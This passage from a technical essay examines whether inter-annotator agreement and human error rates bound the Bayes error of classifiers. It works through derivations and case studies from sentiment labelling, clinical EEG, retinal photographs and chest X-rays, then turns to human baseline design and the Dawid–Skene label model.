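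Less intuitively, the model's lead grew as the annotators' thresholds moved further apart. Suppose two annotators are perfectly consistent, but one chooses class 1 whenever x is above −0.5 and the other whenever x is above 0.5. They disagree on every item in between, or 38% of all items. A model trained on both sets of labels learns a threshold near zero and disagrees with each annotator on only 19%.

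This works because, with two classes, any answer to a disputed item matches exactly one of the two annotators. If they agree on a share A of the items, and the model gives the agreed label on a share a of those, its average match with the two annotators is

A × a + (1 − A)/2

This is higher than A whenever a > (3A − 1)/(2A). The calculation does not depend on how the annotators choose their labels.

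| Agreement between the two annotators | Share of agreed items the model must get right to beat it | Highest possible average match |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 66.7% | 80% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 90% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 95% |

A classifier can therefore easily exceed a low agreement rate. The last column gives the highest possible average score against these two sets of labels, because no classifier can match both annotators on an item where they disagree. This maximum is (1 + A)/2, halfway between the agreement rate A and 100%.

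### Annotators with different class probabilities

The lower bound on the best accuracy also survives if annotators differ. Suppose that, for an item with input x, one annotator chooses label k with probability p_k(x) and the other with probability q_k(x). Suppose also that their labels are independent given x, meaning that for anyone who knows x, one annotator's label gives no further help in predicting the other's. They then agree with probability Σ p_k q_k. This is a weighted average of the second annotator's probabilities, so it cannot exceed the largest of them:

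A ≤ E[max q_k(x)]

The right-hand side is the best possible accuracy against the second annotator's labels. The same argument works with the annotators swapped.

A classifier usually doesn't know which annotator's label it will be scored against. If both are equally likely, the label is k with probability m_k = (p_k + q_k)/2. The product of two numbers is never larger than the square of their average, so Σ p_k q_k ≤ Σ m_k², which is at most max m_k. So the agreement rate A is still a lower bound on the best accuracy. The result extends to larger groups if A is the average agreement over all pairs of different annotators. Differences between annotators lower A, so the bound is often well below what a good classifier can reach.

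The independence condition matters more than whether the annotators are alike. For example, annotators might listen to recorded remarks and label them sarcastic or sincere, while a classifier receives only the transcripts. If half of the remarks are sarcastic and only the tone of voice shows which, the annotators can agree every time while no classifier exceeds 50% accuracy. The annotators' labels are not independent given the transcript, because both depend on the tone. In general, the agreement rate equals the average of Σ p_k q_k plus a term for how strongly the two labels vary together among items that look identical to the classifier. If that term is large enough, agreement can exceed the best accuracy. The hidden variable in Richie and colleagues' simulation had this effect. Annotators who confer, or who start from the same machine-generated suggestions, can also agree more often than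 they would from the inputs alone.

The upper limit from the random-draw model, √A, fails in a different case, when two annotators always disagree about whether a review is positive or negative. A is then zero, so √A is zero too. Yet a classifier that always gives the first annotator's label has 100% accuracy against that annotator and 50% against a label chosen at random from the two. √A assumes that the two labels are independent draws from the same probabilities, which the labels from a fixed pair of annotators are not. Average accuracy against the pair can't exceed (1 + A)/2, which is 50% here.

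For a fixed panel of K annotators, an evaluator can repair the square-root limit by also counting each annotator's agreement with themselves as 100%. The best accuracy against a randomly chosen panel member is then at most

√((1 + (K − 1)A)/K)

With five annotators and 80% agreement, this limit is 91.7%, compared with 89.4% for √A. The difference shrinks toward zero as the number of annotators grows. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) includes self-pairs in the same way to derive an upper bound on the annotators' average accuracy against an unknown truth.

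The lower bound also applies to one annotator who labels the same items twice. In *Multi-center validation study of automated classification of pathological slowing* (2020), which is about programs that detect abnormally slow waves in recordings of brain activity, an expert labelled some segments twice and gave the same answer 82% of the time. The paper concludes that a detector trained on the expert's labels cannot exceed 82% accuracy. But if the two sets of labels were independent draws, 82% would be a lower bound on the best accuracy, which could be as high as 90%. If the expert remembered the first answers, the 82% would be inflated and might not be a reliable lower bound either.

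### Evidence for the ceiling

*Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* offers the most substantial evidence for the ceiling. Its data are 1.6 million tweets that 83 annotators labelled negative, neutral or positive, plus several smaller collections on particular subjects. About 15% of the tweets in the main collection received two labels. The scores below are Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

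| Dataset | Agreement between annotators | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Italian Facebook comments | 0.673 | 0.562 |
| English | 0.613 | 0.516 |
| Polish | 0.571 | 0.536 |
| Environmental issues | 0.510 | 0.397 |
| Slovenian | 0.485 | 0.459 |
| Bulgarian | 0.367 | 0.378 |

The Polish classifier stopped improving at about 150,000 training tweets, when it was close to the annotators' agreement. The Slovenian classifier levelled off at 70,000. The paper cites these plateaus as support for its hypothesis that agreement approximates an upper bound on classifier performance, and attributes the larger gaps for English and the two subject collections to a shortage of training data.

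But a plateau shows only that one kind of classifier, here a support vector machine (an older method) using simple features of the text, has stopped learning from more data. The paper also reports classifiers that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. Besides the Bulgarian one, the German classifier started above the annotators' 0.344, and a classifier for tweets about Dow Jones stocks slightly exceeded the annotators' 0.438. On a version of the F-measure, both the Polish and the Slovenian classifiers passed the annotators. The paper excludes the Bulgarian and German cases by a rule that agreement below 0.4 is too low to estimate the difficulty of a task. Those annotators may well have been unreliable, but the rule removes the cases where a classifier is most likely to exceed agreement.

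The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that agreement predicts how well a model will do. Passonneau, Lippincott and colleagues (2008), in *Relation between Agreement Measures on Human Labeling and Machine Learning Performance*, trained classifiers on seven annotators' labels for texts about art history. On average, the classifiers did better on categories where the annotators agreed more. But the quality of an individual annotator's labelling did not predict how well a classifier learned from that annotator. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, used 46 datasets to test 15 algorithms that predict individual people's ratings. The algorithms were better at predicting the ratings of people who tended to agree with others.

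In Richie and colleagues' first simulation, the model's score was usually higher than the annotators' agreement with each other, but the two still had a correlation of 0.48 across runs. When annotators happened to give the more likely labels, they matched both each other and the model more often. Richie and colleagues suspect that this correlation, combined with the weakness of older models, made agreement look like a ceiling on model performance.

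### When contradictory labels limit the score

Gale, Church and Yarowsky's original idea, that disagreement limits what an experimenter can measure, is also more defensible than the general ceiling. If a test set contains contradictory labels for the same item, no model can match them all, and (1 + A)/2 is the exact limit for two complete sets of labels. But researchers who make this narrower argument often put the limit at A, the agreement level itself.

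In *Label Convergence*, Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2024) apply the idea to object detection, in which a model draws a box around each object in a picture and names it. They used 5,000 pictures from LVIS, a large dataset with 1,203 kinds of object, that two people had annotated independently. Treating one person's boxes as predictions and the other's as the reference, they computed mean average precision, the usual score for detectors, which combines precision and recall. They repeated this on 1,000 random subsets and obtained a range of 62.6 to 67.5. The best detector scored 66.8, so they concluded that models were already near the limit and that the labels were hindering further progress.

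Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst define their limit as a measure of agreement between two people, so the earlier objections apply to it. A detector that averages out individual variation could exceed it. They acknowledge that a model can exceed the limit if most annotators follow the same unwritten convention and the model learns it.

Mean average precision rewards a detector for ranking its surest boxes first, but every human box received the same confidence, so the annotators could not benefit from ranking. Each subset also contained only a tenth of the 5,000 pictures. If sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, as it usually does, the range for the full set would be roughly 64.3 to 65.9, and the detector would already be above it. On two more specialised datasets, of document layouts and chest X-rays, the best models scored far below the estimated limits, so contradictory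 labels were probably not the main limit on their performance.

Researchers who predict ratings on a scale use a ceiling that accounts for the gap between annotator agreement and the best possible score. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compares a model's predictions with people's average ratings of how safe the place in an image looks. A single rating has a reliability (the share of its variance that reflects real differences between images) of only 0.138, but averaging about seven ratings raises it to 0.54. A perfect predictor's correlation with that average would be the square root of the average's reliability, or 0.737. The paper uses this as the ceiling, and its model reached 0.262.

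*Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) reports a kappa of only 0.17 among its human readers and says this "caps everything", because nobody can validate a judge against labels that unreliable. Yet every model it tested agreed with the expert annotator more than the humans agreed with each other. The low agreement is a good reason to distrust that comparison, but it didn't cap the models' scores.

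### Models that learn annotators' habits

A classifier can also exceed the agreement between annotators by learning systematic habits in the labels. Clinical EEGs, which record the brain's electrical activity, provide a disputed example. *Machine-Learning-Based Diagnostics of EEG Pathology* (2020) suggested that accuracies of about 86% in separating normal from abnormal recordings could be close to the theoretical optimum, because earlier studies had found that experts agreed on 86% to 88% of recordings. *Scope and Arbitration in Machine Learning Clinical EEG Classification* (2023) replied that those agreement figures came from only two neurologists, and reported much higher accuracy. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) reported 99.0% accuracy on the TUAB dataset.

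Most earlier models classified short windows of a recording and then averaged the results. The 99% system instead trained a second model to combine them, which suggests that the earlier limit came partly from the averaging. *Reaching the ceiling?* (Kiessner, Schirrmeister et al., 2024) found that performance plateaued at 85% to 87% on TUAB and an expanded dataset, even with larger networks and more training data, and suggested imperfect agreement between annotators as a possible reason. The 99% result shows that such a plateau need not be the limit of the task.

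It is less clear why TUAB is so predictable. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* attributes it to labelling by a single team, but *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?* (2025) reports that software extracted the labels from neurologists' reports and a team of students checked them. If so, the labels may reflect many neurologists' decisions rather than one team's habits. Another possible factor is that the dataset's creators selected recordings for their relevance to the task, so the cases may differ from ordinary clinical ones. Whatever the explanation, the agreement figures do not limit accuracy on TUAB's labels, because they came from other recordings and other readers.

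In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2025) found a similar mismatch when they asked people to redo tasks from a benchmark for language models. On a task of naming the emotion in a text, two annotators agreed with each other 52.1% of the time, and people matched the dataset's existing labels only 45.8% of the time. The best model matched those labels far more often. El Assadi and colleagues attribute this to the model reproducing consistent patterns in the original labels, and they found that apparently superhuman scores often occurred where human agreement was lowest. The samples were small, with 40 to 48 texts per classification task.

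Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, used a simulation to show how such habits can make a score misleading. They generated 3,000 items with known true labels from five classes, then changed some of the labels to imitate annotators' errors. They trained a neural network on 2,000 items with these simulated annotations and tested it on the other 1,000 against both the simulated annotations and the true labels.

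When the errors were random, the network could not learn them, and its score against the altered labels was lower than its real accuracy. When the simulated annotator overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. Below a certain level of agreement, its score was higher than its real accuracy, because the test labels had the same bias. For tasks where the input strongly predicted the true label, this happened at kappas below about 0.55. Where the input was a weak predictor, it could happen even at a kappa above 0.8, a level that many researchers consider safe.

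Two datasets with the same agreement can therefore affect a model's score in opposite ways. Reidsma and Carletta suggest testing whether one annotator's label helps predict the other's on the items where they disagree. If it does, the disagreements contain a pattern that a model could learn, though a negative result doesn't rule one out. The test needs at least three classes, because with only two, the annotators' labels on a disputed item are always opposite. With two classes, a simple alternative is to count the disagreements in each direction. If one annotator says "abnormal" and the other "normal" on 90 of 100 disputed recordings, and the reverse on only 10, they probably have different thresholds, and a model trained on either one's labels can learn that annotator's threshold.

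## When does human accuracy bound the Bayes error?

Andrew Ng's version of the proxy uses human error instead of annotator agreement, and part of it follows directly from the definition of the Bayes error. A person who looks at an input and names a class is one more classifier. No classifier has an expected error below the Bayes error, so a person doesn't either:

R* ≤ human error

The earlier proof for two annotators with different class probabilities also applies here, with the reference label replacing the second annotator's label. It again requires the two labels to be independent given x.

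Human accuracy is therefore only a lower bound on the best possible accuracy. If people mislabel 10% of items, R* could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Agreement rates bounded R* on both sides only because the random-draw model assumes that annotators and the reference label share the same class probabilities. Without that assumption, people's errors may come from fatigue or lack of training, which do not raise R*.

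The inequality holds if the person sees no more than the classifier does, the evaluator scores both against the same kind of reference label, and that label does not depend on the person's own answers.

### Which people to use

In Ng's example, the task is to diagnose a condition from a medical image. A typical untrained person has a 3% error rate, a typical doctor 1%, an experienced doctor 0.7%, and a team of experienced doctors who discuss each image 0.5%. Each figure is an upper limit on R*, so R* is at most 0.5%, the team's error rate. The team counts as a classifier because it turns an image into a label. Ng notes that a larger or more experienced team might do better.

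The choice matters most when a model is already good. For Ng's three models, the table compares the avoidable bias (training error minus human error) with the gap between training error and error on new data. The last column, which is not part of Ng's example, shows the avoidable bias if R* were zero.

| Training error | Error on new data | Gap | Avoidable bias, typical doctor | Avoidable bias, experienced doctor | Avoidable bias, team | Avoidable bias if R* = 0 |
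|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 1 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 1% | 5% | 4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Every choice of human error rate leads to the same advice for the first two models, which is to work on fitting the training data for the first and on generalising for the second. For the third, a developer who uses the experienced doctor's 0.7% sees no avoidable bias and might stop trying to fit the training data better. With the team's 0.5%, the avoidable bias is 0.2 points, twice the gap between training and development error.

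Since R* can be anywhere from zero to 0.5%, the true avoidable bias lies between the values in the last two columns. In each of the three rows, that whole range is either above the gap or below it, so the team's figure gives the right diagnosis even though it does not determine R* exactly. A different figure may suit other purposes. For example, Ng suggests that someone arguing for using a system in a clinic could reasonably compare it with a typical doctor.

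The lowest measured human error rate can be too low by chance. If the team had judged 1,000 images and made five errors, the 95% confidence interval for its error rate would run from about 0.2% to 1.2%, and only the upper end would be a cautious upper bound on R*. Choosing the best of many people makes the problem worse, unless the evaluator then measures that person's error rate on new items.

Some benchmarks go further and choose the best person separately for each item. *SEER* (2025) tests whether language models can find the words in a text that express an emotion. Three crowdworkers annotated each example, and the paper reports their average score and a "best" score, which uses the annotation closest to the reference for each example. Many models beat the average, but only one slightly exceeded the best, and only on one of the two tasks. The "best" score does not bound R*, because nobody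 can select the best annotation without knowing the reference. If three people each answer 70% of questions correctly, independently of one another, at least one of them will be right 97.3% of the time, but a classifier may not be able to reach that accuracy.

### When experts know more than the data

People can make fewer errors than R* if they have information about the particular item that the classifier lacks, such as a conversation with a patient or the tone of voice in the earlier example of sarcastic remarks. General knowledge does not count, because R* is the lowest error of any possible rule for turning x into a label, including rules that encode everything in the medical literature. If the person sees less than the classifier, the bound still holds but is usually looser.

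*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for whether an expert uses information missing from the recorded data, x. The test finds pairs of cases with identical x and randomly swaps the expert's two predictions within each pair. If the expert uses only x, the swaps should make no systematic difference to accuracy. If the swaps usually make the predictions worse, the expert is using information missing from x. The test's null hypothesis is that the expert's prediction and the outcome are independent given x, which is the assumption behind the bound.

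They applied the test to 3,617 emergency-room patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. The recorded data were the nine measurements and observations in the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk. The researchers treated a doctor's decision to admit a patient as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return to hospital within 30 days of being sent home.

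The doctors' decisions were right for 55% of patients, while a simple rule that admits everyone with a score above 7 was right for 79%. Despite their lower accuracy, the doctors appear to have used information that was missing from the data. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical data, both the decisions and the outcomes differed in 44. In 42 of these, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have a bad outcome and discharged the other. Without extra information, the split should have been close to even (p < 0.001).

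The doctors' error rate is therefore not guaranteed to be an upper limit on R* for the nine recorded items. In this case it is far above R*, since the simple rule shows that R* is at most about 21%. More practically, no algorithm restricted to those nine items can use everything the doctors know.

Alur and colleagues' test does not account for decisions that change the outcome, as hospital care may do. The test also needs pairs of nearly identical cases, which are scarce when the inputs have many variables, as images do. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose actions are supposed to affect students' results. If an adviser's actions predict those results in ways that administrative data cannot explain, the adviser may be using other knowledge about the student.

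### When people and models have different targets

The emergency-room doctors' 55% accuracy was lower than the 58% they would have scored by sending everyone home, since only about 42% of the patients had a bad outcome. They admitted 86% of patients and caught 99% of those who went on to have a bad outcome. They accepted many unnecessary admissions to avoid missing a dangerous case, so their accuracy reflects their priorities more than the predictability of the outcome. If they had no extra information, their 45% error would still be a valid, though very loose, upper limit on R*, because no classifier using the same information can have an error below R*, whatever its goals.

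The inequality can fail if human error and R* refer to different labels. For example, if radiologists have a 5% error rate against biopsy results, R* for predicting what a particular radiologist will write in a report could be higher than 5%.

Even changing the answer options creates a different task. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested people on 192 questions about images, using both the original two to five options and a simplified version with the correct answer and one wrong one. Human accuracy was 16 to 21 percentage points lower with the original options. Human error on the easier version could therefore be below R* for the original.

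*CogArena* (2026) has the opposite mismatch. It gives AI agents interactive psychology experiments and compares them with participants in earlier studies. The images in its visual recognition task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study, so people would probably score higher on them than the baseline suggests. The borrowed human error is then likely to be a safe upper limit on R*, but it makes the agents look better relative to people than they are. The paper describes plans to collect new human data for all ten of its tasks.

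### When people supply their own answer key

An annotator scored against their own labels makes no errors, but this does not show that R* is zero. A similar problem arises when the labels come from a majority vote that includes the annotator, because their own vote can push their measured error below R*. For the film reviews, the Bayes error against a majority of three was 9.3%. A member of that panel disagrees with the majority only when both other members choose the opposite label, which happens on 6.7% of reviews, so the member's measured error is not an upper bound on R* here.

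The independence assumption fails again here. When annotators are equally likely to label a review either way, nobody can predict the panel's vote from the text, but each panel member's own label counts toward that vote.

The usual remedy is leave-one-out scoring, which compares each annotator with the combined answer of the others. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) used it to check whether OpenAI's o3 language model could judge how well AI assistants support their users' ability to make their own decisions. The study had 468 crowdworkers rate 900 responses, with an average of 5.2 ratings per response. The agreement between each person and the average of the others was 0.320, while o3's agreement with the human average was 0.583. This comparison slightly favours o3 because its reference average includes one more rating and is therefore a little less noisy. Scoring o3 against the same leave-one-out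 averages would remove this advantage.

Leave-one-out scoring removes an annotator's own vote but not other links between annotators. If annotators discuss the items, or all know something that the classifier cannot see, their answers can still agree too closely for the bound to hold. If they all misread the same visible feature in the same way, the bound still holds for labels that contain the misreading, because a classifier can learn it too, but the bound does not apply to error against the truth. Annotators' agreement can also bound their accuracy against an unknown truth, but only under further assumptions.

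### Tasks that experts could not do

Human error can be far from R*, as photographs of the retina show. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on images from 284,335 patients. One network distinguished men's retinas from women's with an AUC of 0.97 on two separate sets of patients. This means that it rated a random man's photograph as more likely to be male than a random woman's about 97% of the time.

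Ophthalmologists had no known way to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues found that 26 ophthalmologists did no better at this than chance, or than 31 non-experts. With two equally common classes, guessing already gives an error of 50%, so the ophthalmologists' error put no tighter upper limit on R*. Their performance improved greatly after the researchers taught them to recognise features found with the help of a neural network, although the photographs contained the same information as before.

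Training people does not necessarily close the gap. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) used an online quiz to teach people to look at the angle between blood vessels near the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. After 50 practice images, 210 participants each judged 50 more. Their average accuracy was 54%, and combining their answers raised it to 58%. The researchers' network reached 82.9%. The pooled human answers imply that R* is at most 42%, while the network's accuracy lowers that bound to about 17%.

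The best participants scored around 70%, but this may not reflect unusual skill. If all 210 had a true accuracy of 54%, we would still expect the luckiest to score a little above 70% on a test of 50 images. The top scores therefore don't give a reliable upper limit on R*.

The network's AUC of 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91% if its scores for men and women follow normal curves of equal width. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* mistakenly describes it as an accuracy of 97%. Later studies reported lower figures. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reported 86.5% accuracy on images from their original source and 78.6% on images from elsewhere. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus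 photography*, obtained an AUC of 0.80 in a mixed population of eye patients. The AUC rose to 0.90 with three-dimensional scans of the retina.

Some of these differences come from the models and some from the tasks. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) compares networks and lists AUCs of 0.60 to 0.75 for those trained on about 1,700 to 3,300 images, 0.93 for one trained on 174,000, and 0.97 for one trained on 1.8 million. A small study can therefore greatly overestimate R*. But R* also depends on the patients and the type of image, so 86.5% accuracy on one collection does not guarantee that it is possible on another.

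The other well-known case is a patient's self-reported race. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained models that predicted race from X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99, including on data from hospitals that had not supplied the training images. Radiologists widely believed the task was almost impossible. Among the possible explanations tested, body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave at most 0.65. The models still worked on images filtered so heavily that no anatomy was visible.

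Later work points to how hospitals take the images. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) found that technical settings affect the predictions. *Interdisciplinary Expertise to Advance Equitable Explainable AI* (2024) describes a model that associated clearly visible bones with Black race. It also notes that an X-ray's exposure can depend on the direction from which staff take it, which can depend on how ill or mobile the patient is. *RadDiff* (2026) concludes, partly from described differences between images that a classifier had confidently assigned to different groups, that non-biological confounders largely drive race prediction from medical images. This comparison can reveal possible cues, but it does not measure how much accuracy depends on each one.

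The model's low error is an upper bound on R* for that source of images whether the model uses anatomy or exposure, because both affect the image. If hospitals standardised their settings, some of the signal might disappear and R* could rise. The bound doesn't show that the model is medically useful, since a model that relies on exposure may give doctors no information about the patient's body.

In both cases, the model's error gives a much tighter upper bound on R* than human error does. Any classifier's error on new data is an upper bound, and human error is only one of these.

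### The quality of human baselines

Many AI evaluations do not report human performance. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of language-model benchmarks, counted 146 papers that compare models with people and 305 that do not. Kang and colleagues examined 101 reports that introduce benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 give no human baseline, and another 28 give a human score without the number of participants. Only one states a time limit for its annotators, and only one gives the screen resolution.

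To find out how much such details matter, they collected 28,800 answers from 120 people to 960 two-option questions about images. They showed each image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as the participant wanted, and asked the question either before or after showing the image. The online participants' results were as follows.

| Image shown for | Question first shown | Human accuracy | Upper limit on R* |
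|---|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% | 33.1% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% | 31.3% |
| As long as wanted | After the image | 75.8% | 24.2% |
| As long as wanted | Before the image | 81.0% | 19.0% |

In the first row, 13 of the 20 models tested scored higher than people, but only six did in the last row. All four bounds on R* hold at once, apart from sampling error, because a person who sees an image briefly has less information than a model that receives the whole file. A badly designed baseline of this kind exaggerates the models' advantage, but the bound is still valid.

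Human accuracy could be higher than even the last row shows. Each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that most people got wrong with unlimited time and the question shown in advance. For the stronger models that generate text, about three-quarters of these questions came from three benchmarks, two of which use high-resolution images with small details. On one of them, V*, people scored 60.6%, although the benchmark's creators had reported 98.95% for people on the full set. Participants saw the images at a fixed size and could not zoom in. Kang and colleagues recommend the conditions in the last row as a standard reference but do not regard the result as the limit of human accuracy.

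Other choices inflate measured human accuracy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted questions that are easy for people but that models sometimes get wrong. Four people answered each of 315 draft questions, with an average accuracy of 80.3%. The team dropped every question that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly, then removed others that were ambiguous or faulty. The same people's answers to the remaining 136 questions were 90.8% correct.

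The published counts imply that accuracy had already reached 90.8% after the first step, so the rise came from dropping questions that these people had missed. Some of the rise was probably luck. If every answer had an 80.3% chance of being right, regardless of the question, the same rule would raise the measured accuracy to 87.6% even though no question was easier than another. The filter is a sensible way to find easy questions, but a fair estimate of human accuracy on the final set would need answers from new people.

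*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers who report a human baseline to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had and how the developers recruited them. Developers should also describe the conditions of the human test and any important differences from the AI test. Those who report no human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

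## Can annotators' mistakes be told apart from real ambiguity?

To estimate the Bayes error against a careful annotator's label, an evaluator needs to know how much of the disagreement comes from ambiguity and how much from mistakes. Label counts can't separate the two, however many annotators there are. Other kinds of data can help, but each requires its own assumptions.

### Two tasks with the same counts

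Consider two tasks with two classes each:

- In the **careless task**, every item has one correct label, and each annotator independently gives the wrong one 10% of the time.
- In the **ambiguous task**, nobody makes mistakes, but every item has two valid readings. A careful annotator gives the likelier label with probability 90% and the other with probability 10%.

In both tasks, each label is an independent draw with a 10% chance of being the less likely one. The probability that m out of n annotators give the less likely label is therefore the same:

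C(n, m) × 0.1^m × 0.9^(n − m)

Here C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m annotators out of n. Agreement rates, kappa and label shares depend only on how many annotators choose each label, so none of them can distinguish the two tasks. In both tasks, two annotators disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of items, and ten annotators are unanimous on 35%. Adding more annotators, even a thousand, would only make the estimate of the 90/10 split more precise.

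| | Careless task | Ambiguous task |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two annotators | 18% | 18% |
| Bayes error against one annotator's recorded label | 10% | 10% |
| Bayes error against a careful annotator's label | 0% | 10% |

The bounds from the random-draw model still hold for recorded labels, but they don't carry over to careful labels.

Mixtures of the two tasks fit the counts equally well. Suppose that a careful annotator gives the less likely label with probability a, and that every annotator accidentally switches labels with probability e. The share of recorded labels in the minority is then q = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e, which gives

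a = (q − e)/(1 − 2e)

If q is 10%, the mistake rate e could be anything from zero to 10%. If e were 5%, the Bayes error against careful labels would be 5.6%.

Comparing items helps separate mistakes from ambiguity only if mistakes are equally common on all items. Then the mistake rate cannot exceed the smallest minority share on any item. In the mixed dataset from earlier, where 60% of items are certain and 40% are coin flips, the rate would have to be zero, so the coin flips would be ambiguous. But people usually make more mistakes on harder items. An even split could mean that both labels are valid, or that one is correct but so hard to identify that everybody guesses.

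### Mistakes that everyone makes

So far the mistakes have been independent. When annotators make the same mistake, they agree, and the task looks easier than it is.

Suppose 20% of scans show a certain kind of shadow. Every radiologist calls it harmless, but biopsies find cancer in 60% of these cases, and nothing in the image shows which ones. The radiologists are right about all the other scans. They always agree, so their disagreement rate implies a Bayes error of zero. But they are wrong on 12% of all scans when checked against the biopsy results. The best classifier would call every such shadow cancer and still be wrong on 8% of all scans.

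If radiologists with the same training always agree on how to label each scan, the Bayes error for predicting their labels is zero, even if some of those labels are wrong. Adding more radiologists with that training would only make the estimate look more certain.

Partly shared mistakes have the same effect to a lesser degree. If each annotator is wrong on 10% of items, but half of those mistakes are common to everyone, the disagreement rate falls from 18% to about 9.5%, even though the annotators are no more accurate.

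Annotators can make the same mistakes because they share guidelines, training examples or mental shortcuts. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Two annotators may agree consistently because both pay too much attention to how many words the statements share.

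### The Dawid–Skene model

The standard statistical method for combining annotators' labels assumes that every disagreement involves a mistake. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed it for medical records, where several observers may record the same fact about a patient and nobody knows the true answer. Their model makes three assumptions:

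1. Each item has exactly one true class.
2. Each annotator has fixed error rates. For example, an annotator might call a truly abnormal scan normal 20% of the time and a truly normal scan abnormal 5% of the time.
3. Given the true class, the annotators' labels are independent.

The true classes would be easy to estimate if the error rates were known, and the error rates would be easy to estimate if the true classes were known. The method therefore alternates between the two, as the documentation for Toloka's *DawidSkene*, a software implementation, describes. A common starting point is to use the share of votes for each class as its probability. The method then repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

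- **Estimate the annotators.** Treat the current class probabilities as correct, and calculate how common each class is and how often each annotator gives each label to items of each class.
- **Estimate the items.** For each possible class, multiply its overall frequency by the probability that each annotator would give the label they gave. Then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose two classes are equally common and three annotators have estimated accuracies of 95%, 70% and 70%. The first calls a scan abnormal and the others call it normal. The likelihood of these labels is 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 if the scan is abnormal and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if it is normal. The model therefore gives "abnormal" a probability of 78%, even though most of the annotators chose "normal".

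It can learn these accuracies without an answer key because accurate annotators agree with others more often. If two annotators have accuracies a₁ and a₂, and each is equally accurate on both classes, their agreement rate A₁₂ satisfies

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Three annotators give three such equations, which is enough to solve for their three accuracies. In the example, the first annotator agrees with each of the others on 68% of items, and the other two agree with each other on 58%. If all three do better than guessing, their accuracies must be 95%, 70% and 70%.

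This calculation assumes that each item has one true class. In the ambiguous task, the model would estimate a 10% error rate for every annotator. If five people labelled an item and split four to one, the odds for the majority label would be 729 to 1 (again with equally common classes). With enough annotators, every item's class would be practically certain under the model, implying a Bayes error of zero against the true class. That zero comes from assuming one true class per item, since the counts fit a Bayes error of 10% equally well.

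An evaluator can sometimes see that the model fits badly. With a 20% disagreement rate and equally accurate annotators, it predicts that four annotators will split evenly on 6% of items. This matches the even dataset, but in the mixed one they split evenly on 15%. Chew and colleagues describe extensions, such as a 2009 model called GLAD, that let items vary in difficulty. These can fit the extra splits, but they treat a coin-flip item as a very hard item with one true class, so the disagreement still counts as error.

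If most annotators share a misconception, the model can treat their wrong answer as the true label and estimate a low accuracy for the one annotator who was right.

### Disagreement as information about the item

Many researchers reject the assumption that each item has a single true class, at least for some tasks. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, gives the example of someone who, when asked whether everything is OK, replies that they are just mad at their agent. People can reasonably differ about whether that means yes or no.

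Plank uses the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators' labels. They may arise because the item is ambiguous, the annotator is uncertain, or more than one answer is correct. Plank avoids the word "disagreement" because it suggests that the annotators cannot all be right.

Plank groups the Dawid–Skene model with majority voting as methods that reduce variation in annotators' labels to a single label. Other methods keep the variation, for example by training a model on soft labels. Plank accepts that a single label makes sense when people largely agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird. Some differences are still errors, such as those caused by lapses of attention, and Plank calls separating them from valid variation an open challenge. The wider debate about ground truth continues, and the full title of *Position* (2026) states that every ground truth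 is a human construction.

The dispute over the Bayes error is mostly about which label to use as the reference. If both readings of an item are valid and careful annotators choose between them 90/10, the best single answer will differ from a careful annotator's label 10% of the time. The Dawid–Skene model treats the minority's labels as errors, so they add nothing to the Bayes error measured against the true class. The plug-in estimate from raw labels instead counts every mistake as a valid reading.

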